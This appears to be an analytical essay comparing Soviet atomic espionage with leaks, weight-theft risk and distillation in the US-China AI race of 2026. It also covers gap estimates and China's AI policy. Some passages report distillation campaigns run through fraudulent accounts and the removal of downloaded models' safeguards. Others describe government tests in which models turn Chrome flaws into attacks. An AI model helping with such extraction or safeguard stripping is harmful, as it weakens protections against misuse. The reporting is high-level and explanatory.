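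The rival's reasons for pursuing the technology also matter. Washington could have done something about Stalin's fear of American pressure, but not about his expectation of a future war among capitalist states. An offer that addresses only one of a rival's reasons may improve relations without slowing its programme.

A rival's commitment can also come suddenly. The Soviet project grew slowly for three years, then became the country's highest priority within two weeks because the United States had shown what the weapon could do. Talks before that point have to begin while the rival, and very likely much of the leading country's own government, still doubts the technology. The Americans also couldn't see the change when it happened. Stimson wrote in September 1945 that there were signs the Soviets had already begun, but the decree that had turned their small project into a crash programme three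 weeks earlier was top secret.

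## Had spying already given away the secret, and do leaks do the same to AI?

Moscow knew far more about the American bomb project than Washington knew about the Soviet one. One objection to an American offer in 1944 or 1945 is therefore that Stalin had no reason to make concessions in return for a secret his spies had already stolen. Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same spying, that the United States had little to lose by making an offer. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the spies took, when they took it, and whether an offer would have contained anything else.

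### What reached Moscow, and when

The dates below are Ord's, and the two doubtful names are Ord's guesses.

| Date | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | British scientists thought a bomb feasible |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs | Reactors could run on unenriched uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | A description of the implosion bomb, and how to purify plutonium |
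| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Details of the implosion bomb's explosives and initiator |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

*Oscar Seborer*, a Los Alamos paper, confirms that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied at the laboratory during the war. Fuchs was a German physicist in the British programme who worked there from August 1944 to August 1946. Hall was an American physicist, and Greenglass was an American machinist. Historians would name Fuchs or Hall as the most important atomic spy, though Americans usually think of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

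Fuchs's reports on plutonium were especially valuable. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet physicists had no samples to study, so they didn't know how often plutonium atoms split by themselves. The atoms split too often for the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts.

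When Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down in September 1944, Moscow knew that a bomb was feasible and that plutonium offered a route to it, but Hall had not yet described implosion. By the time Stimson wrote his memorandum a year later, Moscow had a description of the weapon, and Fuchs would give his fullest account within weeks. Neither Bohr nor Stimson proposed to hand over the design, but if they had, it would have been worth much more in 1944 than in 1945.

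### The Smyth Report

The US government itself gave away more. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes how carefully Smyth had to balance openness and secrecy. Groves wanted the report to justify the project's huge cost and to make clear to scientists who were about to go home what they could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, but the government could prosecute them for revealing secrets the report left out. Smyth covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but not implosion.

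Ord thinks this was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because they already knew most of it and it mainly confirmed their spies' reports. But Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful, and say the Russian translation helped the project in early 1946, when the Soviets were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium.

The Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, could have helped the Soviets even if spies had already given them the secret. Beria had suspected that the spies' reports were a trap, so an official text that agreed with them was useful. Any Soviet engineer could also read it, whereas Kurchatov had to hide the stolen papers from most of his colleagues. He passed on what he had read as suggestions in meetings, and won a reputation for remarkable intuition.

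The report also gave away one detail by accident. The first edition mentioned that the reactors at Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, had suffered from "poisoning", in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and slow or stop it. Groves had the sentence cut from the second edition, but the Soviets compared the two editions line by line, and the omission showed them that the problem mattered.

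### How many years spying saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project run from one year to three. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, in an account published by Salon (2017), says the spies saved one or two years at most. He had some reason to play down their role, since Soviet scientists found it awkward to learn later how much had come from abroad. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, puts the saving at two years, mainly because Moscow heard about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says the Soviets could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, which implies a saving of two or three years.

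Spying explains little of Washington's surprise at the Soviet bomb in 1949. Groves had predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years, until about 1965. He was wrong by sixteen years, and spying accounts for at most three of them. He had underrated Soviet physicists and engineers, who were good enough to understand what the spies sent and would have built a bomb without it. They later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

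### Four things an offer can contain

An offer to a rival can include scientific facts, engineering know-how, materials and plants, or an open statement of what the leading country is doing. Spying affected each differently.

Scientific facts had lost most of their value before anyone could offer them to the Soviets. The basic physics was public, and Soviet physicists had worked out much of the rest. But the Soviets overlooked some published results. They noticed an American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, only three years after it appeared in a prominent journal, when their spies drew attention to plutonium.

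The American public nevertheless believed in a single "atomic secret" that would give the Soviets a bomb. Scientists tried to correct this, with little success. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret with other countries, while 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Truman's Cabinet argued that month about exchanging scientific knowledge, but the United States had less left to reveal there than in any other part of an offer.

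Soviet spies obtained much of the engineering know-how, but not all of it. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose it because they were under pressure to be quick. However, they could not learn how to run a plant from documents. They lost a year on their first production reactor and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

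Spies could hardly steal materials or plants. Separating uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget and scientific work only 8 per cent, so the information a physicist could carry out on paper came from one of the cheapest parts of the project. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, passed on samples of purified uranium, but they were too small to fuel a reactor. The Soviets also asked for a kilogram of purified uranium through official wartime aid, and the Americans sent them a deliberately impure one. According to The New York Review of Books, a reactor like the one Enrico Fermi built in Chicago would have needed much more uranium than the Soviets could get before 1945.

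The Soviets partly solved their uranium shortage by searching Germany, where Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in 1945. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By Flerov's lower estimate, all the spying saved the same amount of time.

The leaks also made talks less dangerous for the United States, because two secrets its negotiators might have let slip were reaching Moscow anyway. Spies had already reported the uranium purchases, and according to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs told Moscow that the Americans had only a handful of bombs after the war. American staff officers knew less about the stockpile than Moscow did. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that called for 196 bombs, when the country would have about seven at the end of that year.

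### What concealment cost

Stalin knew about the bomb and knew that his allies were hiding it from him, so he could draw conclusions from their silence. Soviet scientists had guessed as early as 1940 that something was going on, when the names of leading American physicists vanished from the journals. Soviet intelligence later learned that American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control, and that Groves had ordered the bombing of a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal.

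The spying therefore made an open statement more valuable in one respect. Shortly before Potsdam, Soviet intelligence reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. Stalin probably saw this report, so he could have checked what Truman told him. He would have found a frank account believable because he already knew most of it was true. Truman didn't know that Stalin could tell a frank account from a vague one, and he gave a vague one, from which Stalin could see that the Americans still wanted to keep him out.

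A frank account might also have told the Soviets something new. Carnegie Quarterly says that Fuchs had reported the plan to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded. In 2018, however, Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan. Holloway's statement deserves more weight because Russia had declassified a great deal in between. If Moscow did not know, following the Interim Committee's advice to tell the Soviets about the coming attack would have given Stalin information his spies had not.

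This is easy to overstate. Stalin was deceiving his allies too, and the concealment confirmed his existing suspicion that capitalist governments would deceive him. One honest conversation in July 1945 could hardly have made up for years of silence, but Holloway's view that it would have helped somewhat seems about right.

Washington also trusted the Soviets less after the spying became public. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet agents had operated in Canada and the United States, and Groves may have been the newspapers' source. Public support for international control fell, and even scientists backed it less as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at the Oak Ridge uranium plants. Historians disagree about how much the espionage changed official policy towards Moscow.

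Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* adds that secrecy probably sped up the arms race after the war, because Americans who wanted a hydrogen bomb relied on inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities. In this case the Soviets were hiding their work, so both countries' secrecy contributed to the race.

### What has leaked from AI companies

The same division works for AI. Published research corresponds to scientific facts, unpublished training methods to engineering know-how, and chips, with the skill to use them, to materials and plants. Model weights are an additional category, with no real counterpart in the 1940s.

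A government concedes almost nothing by offering its rival published research, which anyone can download. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is much more international and public than atomic science was.

Training methods include how to prepare data, which experiments failed, and how to keep thousands of chips working on one model for weeks. Companies guard these closely, but some have leaked. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link them to train large models. While still at Google, Ding had begun setting up an AI company in China.

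OpenAI had a smaller loss in early 2023, when an intruder entered its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach in 2024.

Neither of these cases involved weights. One successful theft of weights could accomplish more than all the Soviet spies did, because the thief would have a finished product. Developers of open-weight models have already published theirs, but the strongest American models are closed, and their weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take.

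Google's stolen files might help a Chinese company run a large data centre better, much as Fuchs's papers helped Kurchatov, but the company would still need the chips to fill it.

### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation is a harder case because the company being copied answers every request itself, and the copier never sees the weights or the training methods.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method, which developers apply to their own models to make cheaper versions, but objected to the lack of consent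 and the deception. Fortune (2026) placed the accusation in a years-old debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The accusations grew over the year. In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), the largest such campaign it knew of. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to a news report on the WDEZ site, it described campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

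The US government took the companies' side that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese firms that the agencies said had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data the company had extracted.

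Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so the agencies' support strengthens its case, though they aren't neutral either. Their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either American model. Either the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or the list is wrong. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about how much any one Chinese model derives from an American one, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

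Chinese officials rejected the charge. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's response, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller one from the commerce ministry. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It also accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry mostly defended distillation and said little about whether the named firms had used fraudulent accounts.

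Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had made a similar point in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning to deny others the methods the leaders had used to get ahead.

Distillation has a limit that Soviet spying lacked. Hall and Fuchs described a bomb that nobody had yet tested, but a developer can learn from a model's answers only if it has access to the model. If the agencies are right that distillation is at the core of Chinese development, Chinese developers depend on American companies continuing to release their best models. Lawful access to those models would then be valuable in a negotiation, although Washington is unlikely to offer it while it treats unlawful access as a threat to national security. If the commerce ministry is right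 that everyone learns from everyone, access is less valuable, and stopping it would slow China less.

### What leaks leave to bargain with

Leaks weaken an advantage in compute the least because chips, like uranium, have to be physically obtained. Smugglers can move them, but nobody can copy one by reading about it. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Washington could offer to relax a rule like this one, a concession that China could not obtain by spying.

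Stimson's offer of a halt also kept its value despite the spying, because Fuchs could give Stalin the design of a bomb but not an American promise to stop making them. Spying may even have made such a promise easier for Moscow to believe, since Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos for eleven months after Stimson wrote and could have reported whether work on the bomb had really stopped. The Americans had nobody comparable in the Soviet project, so they would have carried most of the risk of being cheated. In AI, the equivalent offer would be to delay a training run or hold back a model, and the side that knew more about its rival's laboratories would find the other's promise easier to trust.

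Potsdam illustrates why advance warning is useful even after spies have revealed a secret. A government that learns from a spy about a rival's coming test, or about an accident, has to guess why nobody told it. If an official tells it instead, it gets an explanation and can ask questions. American AI companies announce their models, so the technology's existence is no secret, but governments may still have useful information to share about unreleased systems and unpublished incidents.

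Distillation may make the results of safety testing more useful to share. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is plausible, because a developer that wants a model's coding skills has no particular reason to copy its refusals. China would then have powerful models with weaker protections, and its government would have reason to want what American testers had learned about how such models fail. The US government would have reason to share it, since the harm could spread to other countries.

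Both governments also want to keep strong models away from third parties. According to the WDEZ report, Anthropic found criminals and state-backed hackers using AI to carry out large parts of cyberattacks. If criminals stole the weights of a leading model from a company in either country, they could use the model against the other country. Cold War exchanges about keeping weapons from rogue actors offer a precedent for sharing general security practices. Sharing details would be risky, because a full description of how a laboratory protects its weights would also help the other government's spies.

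### Whether leaks make talks more urgent

Leaks make a lead shorter than it looks, which seems to favour talking sooner. This argument holds for know-how. If a rival will probably acquire a method within a year or two anyway, a leader who wants anything in return for it has to offer it now. Bush and Conant reasoned this way about science in September 1944.

Leaks alone don't reduce the value of some items on the list, such as a promise of restraint or a shipment of chips. Those lose value when the rival can build its own equivalent, which depends much more on factories than on spies. Leaks can also make a rival less interested in a deal about information, since a government that is getting what it wants covertly may see no reason to accept conditions for it.

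Discovering a leak also makes it harder to win domestic support for talks, as American supporters of international control found after February 1946. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to leave distillation out of the September 2026 dialogue, but the quarrel continued. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's protest in October. The November chip rule came in the week of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

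The Chinese government was still willing to talk despite the dispute over distillation. In its September statement, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, but also said China was open to professional discussions in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed on. Stalin's government had no such channel for complaints about the bomb, because neither side would admit what it knew.

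American leaders today can also more easily notice that a lead is shrinking. Companies can count suspicious exchanges in their own records, though they might miss a careful theft of weights. Truman had no such warning. In early 1946 he believed the atomic monopoly would last a long time because Groves had told him so. Fuchs was still working at Los Alamos at the time.

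## Does the United States have a lead large enough to bargain with?

During its atomic monopoly, the United States had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked, but its AI lead over China is a matter of degree. American and Chinese companies both train powerful models, and the best American ones are somewhat better. Estimates from 2026 put the gap at anywhere from practically nothing to about eight months, depending on who measured it.

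### Measuring the gap

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by that score, has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out that April.

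The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. The model roughly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall, and in cyber tasks it equalled an Anthropic model only four months older.

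Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using ratings from Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese model by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, a gap the report describes as effectively closed. The percentage means little, because the zero point on this sort of scale is arbitrary. On a chess-style rating, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

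The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis has moved the most. In July, its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with 57. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?").

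The gap shrank most before the spring of 2025. *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) describes a fall from more than a year to less than three months. Since then, estimates have risen and fallen with each new release. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent for most of the previous year, 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). After Kimi K3 was released in July, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) noted that the model had upset estimates of a six- to twelve-month lag. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

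| Date | Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Combined test scores | 7 months on average |
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | 5 points |
| Spring 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Seven tests | Under 3 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | 39 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tests | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all tests | 6 months |
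| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, old index | 3 points |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro, new index | 18 points |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 within five points of every American model it tried on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and the models were almost level on school mathematics competitions. A test can hardly show a large lead when several models score above 90 per cent, and developers may have trained on public questions. CAISI also has an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on it, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

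Unpublished tests don't always favour the Americans, however. In July, Kimi K3 came second on Artificial Analysis's test of long pieces of office work, ahead of OpenAI's best model. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. The most capable models gained full control on 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 on none. So a model can be three points behind in general and a long way behind in the skill that worries governments most. Ferguson had predicted in June that China would lack Mythos-level hacking ability for at least six months, and these results were consistent with that.

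The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 3 points to 18 partly because the tests changed. In late October the firm added harder software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. According to 祁, Kimi K3 had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Raschka (2026) warns generally that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The old index probably made Kimi K3 look closer to the American models on difficult work than it was, so the wider gap does not mean that China lost 15 points in five months.

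The Decoder suggested that CAISI, a US government body, probably had a political agenda, because its results showed the gap widening while independent results showed it holding steady. The suspicion is fair, because CAISI's stated purposes include securing and advancing American leadership in AI. But CAISI publishes its methods, and its figures of six and eight months both fall within Epoch AI's range.

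All of these comparisons rely mainly on publicly available models. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general release. On the Chrome tasks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, the better of the two public American models scored 41 per cent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Comparing only public models would therefore have put the American lead on these hacking tasks at 20 percentage points instead of 36. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, though those that give away their best models to win users have less reason to.

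The comparisons also leave out how much computing went into the models. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The two came out within three months of each other in 2025, and Grok 4 scored only two points higher. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a similar ratio for private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this excludes what the Chinese state spends. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model and try more experiments, advantages that a test of one model at a time will not detect, although the gap could also be read as American waste.

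The evidence supports a US lead of roughly four to eight months in general ability, and probably a longer one in hacking and difficult software work. Even a short lead can be substantial when the technology improves this fast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. If that length doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks more than three times as long.

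### How AI spreads, and how the bomb did

Published research helps both countries. Chinese developers learned from American papers, and 祁 points out that American companies have since adopted Chinese methods for making models cheaper to run. In 1945, almost all the useful knowledge went from the United States to the Soviet Union.

Open-weight models spread the technology further. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safeguards. However, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the software developer Willison, so downloading it is of little use without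 many data-centre chips.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes much less computation than it used to. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth of the computation that GPT-4 had needed 22 months earlier, and scored far higher. Finally, people take what they know to new jobs. British scientists went home from Los Alamos after the war and helped build a British bomb, even though Congress had cut off official cooperation in 1946. AI companies constantly hire from one another. According to The Next Web, far fewer specialists now move to the United States than before, which should leave more of them working for its rivals.

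Nuclear bombs spread slowly because they need fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium, and every further bomb needed its own supply from a large, conspicuous plant. Klyman and Piliero think chips play a comparable part in AI, and wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. They also explain that controls on chips work less well, partly because civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate. A power station can run without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can check for it, whereas the same AI system may help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. Developers can also copy a trained model at almost no cost.

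| Country | First nuclear test | Time since the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years |
| France | February 1960 | 15 years |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years |
| India | May 1974 | 29 years |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 years |

Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, belongs somewhere in the middle of this list. Eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. By contrast, anyone with enough chips could run Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot published the weights.

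### Matching last year's model

The Soviet Union took 49 months to repeat the first American atomic test. Chinese developers have taken about seven months to match an American AI model, so by that measure AI spreads about seven times as fast as the bomb did.

But matching an old model is much easier than reaching the frontier. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Chinese developers match an American model within months, and by then the Americans have a better one. The Soviets had the same problem. Their 1949 bomb copied an American design from 1945, and by the time they tested it, the Americans had more than a hundred bombs and had improved on the original design. After the Americans tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, the Soviets took three years to test their own.

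How much a lead matters depends on what the follower wants. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, so Stalin got most of what he needed from an obsolete weapon. Some dangers from AI also don't require the newest model. UK AISI and CAISI set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, but many real companies are weakly defended too. An older model would be much less useful against an opponent that protects its systems with the newest ones.

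The claim that AI diffuses faster is therefore true of particular abilities and the dangers that come with them, but not yet of leadership in the field. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability out of other hands would have to take effect within months. The United States and China could, however, negotiate an agreement with each other on the assumption that both will still be ahead of nearly everyone else in a year.

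### What a few months are worth

A country with a narrow lead has little to bargain with. In 1945 the United States could have stopped work for a year and, as it turned out, still have been about three years ahead. A country with a six-month lead would lose all of it by stopping for six months. China would also concede little for access to abilities that its own companies will probably have by next summer. Biden and Xi needed a year to agree on a single statement about nuclear weapons, so negotiations over AI could easily last longer than the lead.

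On the other hand, the American lead in AI has no fixed end date. The atomic monopoly ended for good in August 1949, but a lead of about seven months can last indefinitely if both countries keep improving at the same speed, and this one has already lasted more than three years. Bush and Conant had reason to trade their advantage before it expired. The same reasoning applies today to a single ability, such as finding software flaws, but much less to the American position as a whole. An American official could reasonably respond to the argument for early engagement by saying that the United States will still have a lead to trade next year.

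The US government also doesn't own most of what it might trade. Truman could have ordered a halt to bomb production because the government owned the plants. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. A president would need the consent of American developers, or a new law, to promise that they will delay a model. Washington has firmer control over chip exports, so it could deliver concessions there more easily.

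Xi might be able to give orders to companies more easily than a US president could, but he would have more companies to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

China has one thing to offer that Stalin lacked. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing could promise that its companies would test them more thoroughly before release or keep the most dangerous ones closed. That promise would have some value to Washington even if China were far behind. But it could cover only future releases, and China would lose some influence because its companies win users abroad by offering free models.

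### Whether parity makes agreement easier

A small lead gives the leading country less to offer, but it can also help a negotiation. Zaidi and Dafoe include equal military strength among the changes that might have made international control possible after 1945. Countries at the same level can give up the same thing at the same time, which avoids the Baruch Plan's dispute over who should go first.

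If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap the ability of their models at China's present level, the United States would have to withdraw models already in use. If they set the cap at America's present level, the United States would have to wait for China to catch up. A six-month lead would mean a six-month wait, compared with four years for the lead of 1945. A narrow lead gives the United States little to offer in return for a concession, but the United States also loses little by giving up that lead. A narrow lead therefore suits a mutual limit much better than an offer like Stimson's, in which the leader's restraint was the main inducement.

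SALT shows that rivals can reach a deal when they are only roughly equal. In 1972 the two governments froze their land-based missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number because they had more bombers and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Many Americans still disliked the result, and Congress asked that future treaties not leave the country with lower limits than the Soviet Union. A similar trade in AI might balance American computing power and hacking ability against China's large presence in open-weight models, and it would probably face similar complaints.

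SALT's negotiators could count launchers, however, while there is no agreed way to measure AI capability. An American official can cite CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, and a Chinese official can cite China Daily's figure of 3 per cent. If the Americans believe their lead is wide, they will ask for concessions before giving any of it up, and if the Chinese believe it is tiny, they will refuse to make them. Near parity would therefore help the two countries reach a deal only if both accepted the measurements showing it.

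### When the gap moves during the talks

Published estimates of the gap varied widely during 2026. Just before Trump went to Beijing in May, his government estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was eight months behind. By late July, a Chinese model was three points below the top of a leading index. By early December, no Chinese model was in the top ten. An American negotiator who set terms by the latest figures would have asked for a lot in May, little in July and a lot again in December.

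Expectations about the gap can hinder a deal as much as the gap itself. A government has a reason to postpone a deal if it expects to catch up or to be further ahead next year. In 2026 each side could find evidence for the forecast it preferred. Even after signing, the country that gained ground would be tempted to ask for better terms.

祁 thinks the gap may now start to widen permanently. American companies are blocking distillation while using their own best models to develop the next ones, so a better model could bring faster progress as well as more customers. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If Chinese developers kept improving at the old pace, a seven-month lead would grow in a year to the equivalent of almost eighteen months of their progress. But Kimi K3 came close to the leading models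 nine months into this supposed acceleration, and METR's estimate covers only one company. 祁 concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say such a divide exists.

If the gap widened in this way, early engagement would appeal more to China and less to the United States. But the United States might regret waiting. In the SALT talks, it kept its lead in multiple warheads out of the agreement, expecting the lead to last. Within a few years the Soviets were fitting multiple warheads to missiles larger than the American ones, and American officials were worrying about the safety of their own silos.

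Negotiators can reduce the problem by choosing terms that don't depend on who is ahead. Klyman and Piliero recommend the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. It governs how warships behave near one another and requires notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Because it doesn't limit the ships themselves, neither navy had to reopen it when the other launched something new. They suggest similar notice of AI accidents and large training runs. A limit on what AI systems can do would need constant revision. The SALT freeze on launchers was set to last five years, but a comparable AI agreement might be out of date in five months at the pace of development in 2026.

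## Is China as committed to its own AI as Stalin was to his bomb?

For a decade, China's leaders have been publishing plans for the country to build its own advanced AI and the chips that AI runs on. On that evidence, they are at least as committed as Stalin was to his bomb. But Stalin wanted one weapon as soon as possible and copied an American design to get it. In 2026 the Chinese government limited its companies' purchases of American chips that would have sped up their work, which suggests it cares more about independence than speed.

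### Ten years of plans

The Chinese state invested in chips before it had much of a policy on AI. In 2014 it set up a national semiconductor investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of roughly $100 billion. Local governments have their own funds, so total state investment is hard to estimate.

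The government then made plans for AI. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, shows that in May 2016 the government valued AI mainly as a new source of economic growth. The more ambitious New Generation AI Development Plan came out in July 2017. According to China Justice Observer (2017), its goals were to keep pace with advanced AI elsewhere in the world by 2020, make significant breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world by 2030. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

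China's current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. Ma, a South China Morning Post reporter, noted that the Communist Party's proposal for it, published in October 2025, made technological self-reliance a major goal for the first time in at least a decade. The previous plan had already described self-reliance as a strategic support for national development, but the new proposal used stronger language, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other fields. The final plan's goals include high-performance AI chips, software to support them and research on new kinds of model, according to AI News (2026).

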